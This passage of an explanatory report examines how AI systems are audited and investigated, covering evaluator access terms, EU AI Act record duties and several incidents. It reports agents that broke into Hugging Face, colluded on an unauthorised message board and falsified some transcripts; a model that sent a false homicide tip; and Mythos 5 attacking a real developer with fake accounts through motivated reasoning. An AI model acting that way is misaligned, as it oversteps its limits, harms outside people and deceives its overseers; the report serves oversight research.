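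METR also concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. But readers can't check much of the reasoning. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR as saying that some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk were redacted. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

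A member of the public who accepts the estimate is therefore trusting METR instead of Anthropic. That is an improvement, because METR has less to gain from a reassuring answer and saw the private data. But the public still doesn't have enough information to repeat the calculation.

In both autumn reviews, the private evidence was more worrying than the public text, but two reviews of one company's report are too few to establish a general pattern. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that, except where noted, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. Such a statement is useful even when the evidence stays secret, because readers learn whether the missing information matters.

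METR has also criticised an argument without showing that its conclusion was false. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report claimed that there was a very low catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR had also seen non-public material, so the weakness was not just due to Anthropic's cuts to the public version.

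The report was also due to change. METR (2026) published an original and an updated review in May, and expected Anthropic to revise the public text as the updated review anticipated. The same thing had happened in March with a report on sabotage by Opus 4.6, for which METR (2026) reviewed versions dated 11 February and 3 March. Anyone who quotes METR's view of the Opus 4.6 report has to give the date of the version reviewed, for the same reason that a test score needs a model version.

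The full March review by METR (2026) separates public from non-public evidence. An outsider can at least recheck the public evidence, which includes Anthropic's report and system card, outside research, and METR's own measurements of how long a task Opus 4.6 can complete.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the October misalignment review and to redact any part of it. It made no redactions. METR made minor changes after Anthropic's comments but changed none of its conclusions. A less cooperative company could have used the same terms to suppress the review.

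Five days before that review appeared, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced different terms for future work. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff now have company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They still can't access customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and company practice, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may challenge these redactions in public without revealing what they cover.

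Other evaluators get less. CNA describes three tiers of access:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed; redactions allowed, and evaluators may challenge them |
| 3 | Similar to an employee's | Similar to tier 2 |

METR is in the top tier, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest while it reviews the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. So "an independent evaluator reviewed this chapter" can mean quite different things within one document.

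Financial ties matter as well. Anthropic's criteria for independence exclude evaluators that hold equity in the company. But *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, reports that Anthropic will directly fund the work of Accenture, a consulting firm that has run a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Accenture might still do careful work, but a reader should know about the connection before relying on that work.

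OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four outside assessors. METR had already investigated an incident at OpenAI that summer.

| Assessor | What it examines |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment or controls |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) |
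| Transluce | The quality and scope of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training |

The assignments also differ in length and audience. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, while Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will stay for four months. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers but will also publish findings.

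Apollo's access covers agreed claims, particular models and set periods. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* explains that OpenAI can withhold material because of technical obstacles, security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable. The same limit applies to redactions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, and Apollo may explain how the removal affects what readers can judge.

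A stricter rule applies to conversations. Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, for example from the system's logs. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes these terms from Apollo's announcement. The terms protect OpenAI from rumours, but they could keep a true account out of the report if nobody wrote anything down.

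The claims Apollo will assess include that models have not attempted subversion during OpenAI's internal use and that the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable. The evidence for the first claim depends on the second, because a search that found nothing would be much less reassuring if a model could plan sabotage without leaving signs in its reasoning. Apollo may have to report both that the search found nothing and that the search method is doubtful.

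Critics say the programme falls short of the employee-like access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must inform OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Von Arx argues that employees help outsiders find what they have missed, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

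The objection is serious for any auditor who works from a list of agreed claims. An auditor can request the logs for a system it knows about, but may need a chance conversation to learn that another system exists.

### Audit Cards

Readers can only allow for such limits if auditors disclose them. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose a short document that describes an audit, much as a model card describes a model. They name six kinds of information that an auditor should report and justify. A card for an audit of the insurer's €500 rule might contain the following.

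| Information | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Auditor's identity | Name, experience with payment systems, fee, other business with the vendor |
| Scope | Bank transfers above €500 in March; vouchers excluded |
| Method | 300 test claims, plus a comparison of the bank's payment list with the approval log |
| Access | The live assistant and the insurer's logs, but not model M's weights |
| Integrity of the process | The vendor knew the week of the tests but not the test claims; it read a draft and requested two changes |
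| Review | A second firm repeated the comparison for 50 payments |

Several of these entries would change how a reader interprets a clean result. The vendor knew which week the tests would run, so it could have switched on the approval step only for those days. The tests also excluded vouchers, which leaves some payments untested.

Staufer and colleagues found that most existing evaluation reports left out important context, such as the auditors' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and level of access. They propose recording this context in an "audit card". METR's statements about scope, access and redaction already supply part of what such a card would contain.

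An Audit Card is also descriptive documentation, so a careless or dishonest auditor can get it wrong. But several entries are fairly easy to check. The vendor knows what access it gave and whether it asked for changes, and the second firm can confirm that it repeated the comparison. The hardest entry to check is probably the auditor's other business with the vendor, since both might prefer to leave it out.

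## Reconstructing what happened after an incident

An incident investigator arrives afterwards and has to work with whatever records exist, whereas an auditor can choose a period and tell the firm in advance which records to keep. Suppose the insurance assistant paid €2,000 into a stranger's account on a Tuesday afternoon and the customer complained on Friday. The table lists what an investigator would have to recover and how documents from before the assistant's release might help.

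| To recover | Evidence from that afternoon | What earlier documents may contain |
|---|---|---|
| Exact version of the system | Deployment records, hashes of the files in use | The version at release |
| Inputs | The customer's message and photographs, the system prompt, anything in memory | The kinds of input the assistant accepts |
| Sequence of actions | Timed tool calls, including failed attempts, and the bank's own record | The tools available to it |
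| Safeguards active at the time | Settings in force, filter logs | The safeguards its makers planned or tested |
| Approvals | Reviewer's name, time, amount, recipient | The rule on who should approve |

Even if accurate, the right-hand column describes only how the makers intended the assistant to work. The rule that a person reviews every payment above €500 is compatible with several accounts of that Tuesday. An engineer may have switched off the approval step, or a reviewer may have approved the payment without looking at the account number. Or the reviewer may have approved the right account, which a software fault then changed. Different people would be responsible in each case, and only records from that afternoon can show which one happened.

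### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the break-in. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they learned.

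Public documents would have been of little help in reconstructing the incident. About 5% of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had a system card, and about 95% ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI calls HPIM. OpenAI had also disabled the safeguards it uses in commercial products for the test, according to Metz and Stone in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*. The system card therefore did not cover the model that most of the agents used, and its description of the product's safeguards did not apply to the rest.

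OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records the researchers read date from 7 July or later. The investigation therefore did not cover earlier and later parts of the incident. An OpenAI team had noticed models reaching the open internet by 26 May, and agents continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

The researchers and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, which covered the models involved, their instructions, the order of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration between agents, and whether the test had contributed. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned remedies were adequate.

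The researchers had two main sets of records. One was a copy of a message board that the agents had set up without permission, containing over 70,000 messages and files. The other was about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's reasoning and actions. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for more data, and they talked to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

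OpenAI selected the first set of about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. That set is poor evidence of how many agents saw the message board and stayed out of the attack, because the search would tend to miss those agents. In mid-August OpenAI added an overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts from agents that had interacted with the board. The final report estimates that roughly 1,200 agents participated on the board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

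To check how complete the new set was, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. A sample of 100 can't support a much stronger claim, because even if they had traced every message in it, up to about 3% of all the messages could have come from agents outside the set, at 95% confidence. Most transcripts were also missing a small part of the agent's activity, so the set contained a little over 90% of what the agents did on the board.

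The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. An investigator needs those times to tell whether one agent copied another. OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct them in the time available, so the researchers estimated them and checked their method against exact times for 20 actions.

Agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts. Every case the researchers found was small in scale, but they could not rule out cases they had missed.

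The transcripts had gaps, but the reasoning in them changed the explanation of the incident. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, published before the investigation, describes the agents' goal as stealing the test's answers. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. Hugging Face's own analysis had counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, but a victim's logs seldom show why an intruder acted.

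The victim's records were still a useful check because OpenAI didn't control them. Hugging Face reported cutting off the agents' access on 13 July, and the transcripts are consistent with that date.

### An AI model as the main reader

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. At three words to every four tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 150 hours to read a transcript of 3 million tokens. The three researchers therefore had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. OpenAI provided the model for free, and the researchers used about $400,000 worth of it, or roughly $300 per transcript.

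These analysis agents produced more than a thousand pages and made mistakes that the researchers didn't catch for some time. One agent missed a large part of the data behind a draft chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Greenblatt wrote that the agents' reports were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

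The analysis agents also tended to be biased in favour of the agents they were reading about. One summary did not make clear that the behaviour it described was plainly malicious and deceptive. The researchers had a second analysis agent review the same behaviour, and it suggested that the first summary may have been too harsh. A second agent of the same kind is a weak check because it is likely to share the first one's faults.

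A worse possibility is that the analysis agents misled the researchers on purpose. GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the incident and cooperated with other agents in activity it knew to be unwanted. Wijk and colleagues found no case of it lying in its analysis, but were not confident they would have noticed. A model from another developer might have made different mistakes, and the researchers could have read the records themselves wherever the two models disagreed.

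Some results depend on the model's judgement more than others do. A simple program can recount the messages on the board, but the report's categories for them, and many of its anecdotes, depend on how GPT-5.6 Sol interpreted very long and obscure texts. Wijk and colleagues think a reasonable human with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. They also say they couldn't have done a similar investigation in the same time without AI.

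### Access terms and their critics

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. The researchers' private version quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 direct quotations to protect its intellectual property, so the researchers paraphrased some of the others. They state at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to their conclusions.

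A reader also has to trust the researchers' choice of words. OpenAI gave feedback beyond the redactions, and the researchers changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. They took no payment, but they admit that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced judgement calls in the drafting. They stand by their substantive claims.

A month before the report, METR described what a thorough investigation would require, and The Decoder summarised the proposal. METR's proposal is a useful standard for judging the access it got.

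| METR's proposal | What the researchers had |
|---|---|
| Use of every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not HPIM |
| Complete transcripts, or the test environments | Most of the relevant transcripts for about a week |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None, because training was out of scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

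Fortune (2026) reports that Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, thinks OpenAI's terms made a truly independent investigation impossible. He compared it to investigating a plane crash after someone had destroyed the wreckage. The comparison fits HPIM fairly well, since OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model and said even its own researchers couldn't use it. But OpenAI handed over more transcripts when the outside researchers pointed out gaps, so the comparison fits the transcripts less well.

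Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research, objected to the scope. He thinks the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own systems was probably more important for judging how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI is fixing the problem, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* covers the whole two months, in less depth. In it, OpenAI says it brought in outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. The METR and Redwood researchers didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, so their work can't be taken as support for its account of the other weeks.

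These objections are about how much the investigation covered, and they don't show that its findings about that week are wrong. The short visits threatened accuracy more directly. Cotra told reporters that the team's view of the incident "changed in big ways" over the six days, and that they learned only on the last day about the complex way the agents had organised themselves. If OpenAI had kept to the original two days, the researchers would have published a less accurate report, perhaps without knowing it.

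OpenAI replied that the collaboration sets an important precedent and that it will use what it learned to better support future investigations. Two legal experts quoted by Common Dreams pointed out that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so with OpenAI's consent.

### A false tip found after 72 days

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, the Anthropic model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* that the model was making up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carrying them out.

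Anthropic discovered the tip 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police nine days after that, on 7 October. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*, Anthropic ended the automated test and added a further check for future tests. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable.

This incident was easier to reconstruct than the Hugging Face one because it involved only one form, and two organisations had separate records of it. Once Anthropic had told them, the police found the tip in their own files, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators. The police record alone hadn't led anyone to suspect an AI model, and Anthropic's records could not show what the police had done with the tip.

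The records don't show whether the model broke its instructions. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, Anthropic had forbidden logins, new accounts, purchases, entering personal data and any destructive submission, but not filling in forms. Whether a false tip in a murder case is "destructive" depends on what whoever wrote the instruction meant, which a fuller transcript wouldn't show.

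An organization can discover an incident late only if the records still exist. If Anthropic had deleted its test transcripts after 60 days, there would have been nothing to find on 28 September.

Anthropic also searched old transcripts after a different set of incidents, in which its models reached the open internet during cybersecurity tests. It scanned 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. In one group, a first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed them. Anthropic reports that the search found the four known incidents and no others as serious.

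Checking whether a search finds the four known cases is a sensible test, but a small one. A search that misses half of all such cases would still find all four about one time in sixteen. A search designed with these four cases in mind would also do better on them than on unknown ones.

### Replays

Between 25 and 28 July, agents went beyond the limits of a cybersecurity test run by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. UK AISI found 19 such cases in 10 of its 122 test runs, and 17 of the 19 cases involved Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the most serious case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure a person to accept it.

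The attack may have been an honest mistake. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the model had written that the site hosting the project was probably real, but it appears to have concluded that the developers were part of the test. The transcript can't show whether this belief led to the attack, because the model may have already decided to attack and then written down a reason.

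The institute tested the explanation with replays that returned the model to the same situation with one fact changed. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* describes these replays.

1. The researchers wrote a standard summary of what the model had done so far.
2. They gave the model this summary and let it continue, or asked it whether continuing would be harmful.
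3. In some replays they edited the summary to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the test.
4. They compared how often the model attacked with and without the edit.

The edit did not make attacks rarer, as it should have if the attack had been an honest mistake. When asked, the model often agreed that attacking would be harmful, then attacked anyway when allowed to continue. Its wrong justifications also all supported the idea that the target was simulated, whereas honest mistakes would probably have gone in both directions. The institute calls this motivated reasoning.

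A replay can't establish that the model believed the edited summary. In a test full of invented people, the model might take a statement that one of them is real as another part of the scenario. But that would not explain why the model called the attack harmful when asked about it directly.

Anthropic also ran replays to find out whether other models would have done the same. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of replays from a particular point in the transcript, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%. The set-up alone therefore doesn't explain the attack. The 83% applies only once a run has reached that point, and 112 of the 122 runs in the original tests had no such case.

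Replays require the original model. OpenAI's decision to lock HPIM away may have been a sensible security measure, but it prevented METR and Redwood from testing any explanation on the model behind about 95% of the agents.

The insurance vendor could use the same method for the €2,000 payment if it had kept the inputs and the developer still offered the version of M in use that day. Suppose the customer's message contained a pasted line with the stranger's account number. With payments disconnected, the vendor could send the original message 100 times and a copy without that line 100 times. If the assistant chose the stranger's account 70 times with the line and never without it, the line almost certainly affected the choice. A single replay would show little, because the same model can answer the same message differently each time.

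### The video of the Cruise crash

An older case involving a driverless car shows that an investigation is much easier when the main record is short and plain. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

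Cruise's first written report to the federal road safety regulator described the collision but left out the dragging, which the car's cameras had recorded. California's motor vehicle department said Cruise staff at first showed it only the footage up to the initial stop, and that it received the full video on 13 October. Cruise maintained that it had shown the full video from the start. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that staff had meant to let regulators see the dragging for themselves. The firm said poor internet connections had interfered with the video in some meetings, and nobody had pointed out the dragging.

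In November 2024 Cruise admitted to filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. Anyone who watched the video could see within a minute or two what the report had omitted. No regulator could read 1,300 transcripts of millions of tokens each that quickly, so an omission from a written account of them would be much harder to spot.

But Cruise had the video, and a regulator who had seen only the first part needed some way to learn that there was more. Investigators who depend on a company for AI records have the same problem and may not even know which records exist.

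### Finding out who did what without logs

Responsibility is hardest to trace when several agents share a task. Suppose the insurance assistant asks a second agent to look up the customer's account, and that agent uses a search tool from another firm. If the log lists only the second agent, the investigator can't tell whether the assistant gave it the wrong name or the tool returned the wrong number.

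Nian and colleagues tested a method for recovering some of this information when the logs are gone. The method, implicit execution tracing, is related to watermarking. Each agent has a secret key that makes it slightly more likely to choose certain words. An investigator with the keys can later score each stretch of the finished text against every key and mark where one agent seems to take over from another.

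In groups of four to six agents, the method assigned 82–87% of tokens to the right agent. It also recovered the order of the agents' contributions, with a similarity score of 0.91 to 0.95 out of 1.

The method did much worse when the researchers removed all the agents' identifiers. It got 21.5–24.5% of attributions right, while the methods they compared it with got 0–4.2%. Random guessing among four to six agents would be right 17–25% of the time. The other methods' very low scores suggest that the measure is stricter than a simple choice among agents, but an investigator would have little basis for blaming an agent when about three-quarters of the attributions are wrong.

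At best, the method identifies who wrote a piece of text. It can't show who approved a payment or whether anyone altered a record, and it works only if the developer built the keys in before the incident. A developer who planned that far ahead could also have kept proper logs, but the signal, unlike a log, stays with the text when somebody copies it into an email or a report.

### The cost of a log that is hard to alter

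Nian and colleagues rank logs by how well they resist tampering. An ordinary database ranks lowest, since anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed. A log that lets users add entries but not delete them ranks next. The third level is a hash chain, in which every entry includes the hash of the one before. If someone changes an amount in an entry from €2,000 to €200, that entry's hash changes and no longer matches the one stored in the following entry. At the highest level, the system also signs the entries.

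Aegis, their group's program for checking tool calls, writes logs of this last kind and can also block a call or send it to a person. In a test of 1,000 consecutive calls, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and the delay was no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A language model usually takes 1 to 30 seconds to answer. If the insurance assistant made 20 tool calls for one claim, the checks and records would add about a sixth of a second.

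Speed is therefore a poor reason not to keep such a log. However, Aegis also wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. At that rate, an assistant that made 10,000 payments a month would have about 120 held up by mistake. A firm that wanted only the records could leave the blocking off.

A signed chain doesn't help if the firm that holds the signing key rewrites the whole chain and signs it again. The insurance vendor could rule out most such rewriting by sending the newest hash to an outside timestamping service every hour. Because the entries are linked, that one hash covers every earlier entry.

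### Privacy and storage

Text transcripts need little storage. A transcript of 3 million tokens takes up about 12 megabytes, so 1,300 of them would fit on a phone. METR and Redwood spent the $400,000 on reading transcripts. Storing everything needed for a replay takes more space, because it includes old model weights and copies of the test environment. For the insurance assistant, it would also include every customer's photographs.

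Privacy is the more serious objection to fuller logs. To explain the €2,000 payment, the investigator needs the customer's message, bank details and perhaps pictures of the inside of a home. An investigator might need a log that holds this for every customer perhaps once a year, but it would attract thieves the whole time. Nian and colleagues treat privacy as a limit on how firms may collect, keep and redact evidence. Restricting access can also slow an investigation, as privacy rules did in August 2025 when Anthropic's engineers were searching for the server faults.

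The vendor could keep the log's full messages and photographs for, say, 90 days, and its times, versions, amounts, settings and approvals for several years. If someone complained about a claim, the vendor would stop deleting anything connected with it. Anthropic found the Philadelphia tip after 72 days, so a 90-day limit would have left 18 days to spare.

When the vendor deletes a message, it can keep the message's hash. If the customer later produces a copy, the vendor can hash the copy and compare the two hashes to check whether it matches the message the assistant received. This is less safe for short items such as account numbers, because someone who obtained the hashes could try every possible number until one matched. For those, the vendor should combine the number with a secret key before hashing it, and store the key separately from the hashes.

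## What regulators can inspect

As far as two legal experts knew, everyone who examined the Hugging Face break-in had OpenAI's consent. A regulator can demand evidence without the company's consent, but it can't obtain records that nobody kept. The EU AI Act addresses this for high-risk systems by requiring the provider to write a technical file before the system goes on the market, build the system to record events automatically, keep the file and the logs, and report serious incidents. Authorities can then ask for the file, the datasets and, under stricter conditions, the source code.

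### When the duties start

The EU postponed most of this chain in July 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the Act, which contain the rules that classify a system as high-risk, the requirements for such systems, and the duties of providers and deployers. The two main reasons it gives are that technical standards are late and that member states have been slow to set up their authorities.

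| Duty or power | Article | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | 11 and Annex IV | 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III; 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I |
| Automatic logs and their retention | 12 and 19 | The same two dates |
| Keeping the documentation | 18 | The same two dates |
| Reporting serious incidents | 73 | 2 August 2026, but see below |
| Authorities' access to evidence | 74 | 2 August 2026 |

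Sources give different start dates for incident reporting. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* page and Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, both give 2 August 2026. Latvijas Banka, the Latvian central bank, gives the two later dates. The amending text supports August 2026, because it does not change Article 73. But Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define them start later, so providers probably have nothing to report under it before December 2027. Guidance from before the amendment also needs careful reading, such as the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, which still gives the August date.

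Some high-risk systems will stay outside the rules for longer. A provider that lawfully puts one unit on the market before the start date can keep selling the same type and model under the old conditions until it significantly changes the design. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Suppose the insurance assistant counted as high-risk under Annex III and the vendor first sold it in November 2027. A regulator who visited in 2029 would have to decide whether two years of edits to the prompt, the tools and the model amounted to a significant change. The best evidence would be a dated record of every edit, which these rules would not have required the vendor to keep.

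### The file and the logs

According to the European Commission, the Annex IV file covers the system's intended purpose, architecture, risk management system, cybersecurity measures and a plan for monitoring the system after sale, as well as the versions and test reports described earlier. It must also describe any changes to the system that the provider has planned in advance.

The July amendment lets small and medium-sized firms, and somewhat larger ones that the EU calls small mid-caps, give this information in a simplified way. The Commission has to design a form, and outside assessors have to accept it. This will save small vendors work, but inspectors may have less to check in the file.

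Article 12, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the logs to record events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, and events that the provider and deployer need for monitoring. It sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

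The provider of any other high-risk system has to work out which events are relevant. The March log with no approver field might therefore comply with Article 12, even though an auditor couldn't use it to check the €500 rule. The EU already requires an equivalent field for face recognition, so it could presumably require one for other systems in which a person has to approve the result.

A provider must keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 18* page, but it can delete logs after six months unless the system's purpose or another law calls for a longer period. If the assistant makes a series of wrong payments on 1 March and an inspector arrives on 1 October, the vendor could already have deleted the March log. The inspector would then have a full description of the approval step but no record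 of whether it worked that day. Yet the Commission's AI Office, which supervises some of these systems, can impose a fine up to five years after an infringement ends.

### Who assesses a system before it is sold

Before a high-risk system goes on the market, the provider has to show in a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements. The European Commission's *Article 43* page, read with the July amendment, gives several routes for this assessment. Some involve a notified body, an outside assessor that a national authority has designated.

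| System | Who carries out the assessment |
|---|---|
| Biometric system (Annex III, point 1) that fully follows official European standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometric system for which those standards are missing, or which follows only part of them | A notified body |
| Any other use in Annex III (points 2 to 8) | The provider alone |
| Product under a law in Section A of Annex I, such as a medical device | Whoever the product law requires, which may be a notified body |
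| System that falls under both Section A of Annex I and Annex III | Whoever the product law requires |

If the insurance assistant fell under points 2 to 8, the vendor would assess its own file, and nobody outside the firm would have to read it before the first sale. The Commission may later bring notified bodies into these cases, but it would first have to consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether there are enough notified bodies.

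Annex I products might not get an outside assessment either, because some product laws let a manufacturer skip the notified body if it follows official standards. The amendment confirms that a manufacturer can still do this after adding a high-risk AI component, provided the standards or common specifications it applies also cover all the AI Act's requirements for the system.

Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, a notified body can have full access to the training, validation and test data where it needs them, and can ask the provider for more evidence or further tests. If the provider's tests don't satisfy it, it must run its own. It can visit the premises and must carry out periodic audits after approval. It can examine the trained model and its parameters only when all other reasonable means have failed.

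The notified body's certificate can still go out of date, like any other document. The provider must tell the notified body about changes that could affect compliance, so the provider first judges which changes those are. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but for systems that keep learning in use, changes the provider described in the original file don't count as substantial. A firm that changes its product 200 times a day, as Anthropic did with its website and app last August, couldn't send every change to an assessor, and most of them wouldn't matter. An auditor could check a random sample of the unreported changes to see whether the provider was right to leave them out.

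### What authorities can demand afterwards

Once a system is on sale, national market surveillance authorities take over its supervision. For a system that a bank or insurer uses directly in its financial services, this authority is normally the financial supervisor. According to the European Commission's *Article 74* page, providers must give these authorities full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and test datasets, as far as the authorities need them for their work. Access can be remote. Article 21 of the Act also lets authorities request logs under the provider's control.

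Source code is harder to get. The authority has to give reasons and show that it needs the code to assess conformity. It must also have already tried tests and checks based on the provider's data and documents, or found that these aren't enough. Testing first makes sense for the €500 rule. An inspector can submit a test claim for €600, and if the assistant pays it at once, the inspector knows the approval step failed without reading the code. The code becomes useful when all the test claims stop for review but the inspector suspects an exception that the tests didn't cover, such as vouchers.

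The categories fit a language-model application less well. Article 74 doesn't specify whether a system prompt or a settings file is documentation or source code. If the vendor keeps the €500 limit in a settings file, the inspector could see it on the first day if the file counts as documentation, but only after weeks of testing if it counts as source code. Article 74 also doesn't mention the trained model's weights, although a notified body can sometimes examine them.

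The vendor also can't hand over M's training data or weights, because only M's developer has them. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. In July, the European Union added fines for breaking this duty. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The vendor could use the agreement to get notice of every change to M and a copy of the relevant server logs.

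With some exceptions, the Commission's AI Office, rather than a national authority, supervises a system when its provider, or another firm in the same group, also developed the general-purpose model it uses. If M's developer sold its own insurance assistant, the AI Office would supervise the developer, and a national authority would supervise the insurer that used the product. Investigating one wrong payment might then require both authorities.

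AI Office officials can enter business premises, examine and copy records, question staff and record the answers, and seal rooms. They can order a firm to give access to its AI systems, explain them, and retain data. A firm may ignore a simple request for information, but any answer it gives must be correct. If it ignores a formal decision, it can face daily penalties.

METR and Redwood had no such powers at OpenAI, where they couldn't search the company's systems themselves. But the AI Office can enter only premises in the EU, so for a developer whose engineers and servers are in California, it would have to rely mainly on requests, remote inspection and the threat of fines.

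Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, now have to ask the market surveillance authority for documentation under the Act. The market surveillance authority must obtain the documents from the firm if necessary and pass them on without undue delay. An equality authority that can already question the firm directly under another law keeps that power.

### Checking one signed test report

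Annex IV requires responsible staff to date and sign the test reports in the vendor's file. Suppose an inspector reads in one report that on 12 March, release 12 of the assistant handled 470 of 500 test claims correctly. The inspector could break this into smaller statements and look for evidence outside the report to check each one against.

| Statement | Evidence to compare it with | What might turn up |
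|---|---|---|
| The vendor tested release 12 | Hashes in the test log and of the files on the live servers | The vendor tested a trial build |
| The test took place on 12 March | Code commits and the bill for computing time | Engineers finished release 12 on 20 March |
| There were 500 test claims | The test dataset and its earlier versions | The vendor dropped 40 difficult claims after a first run |
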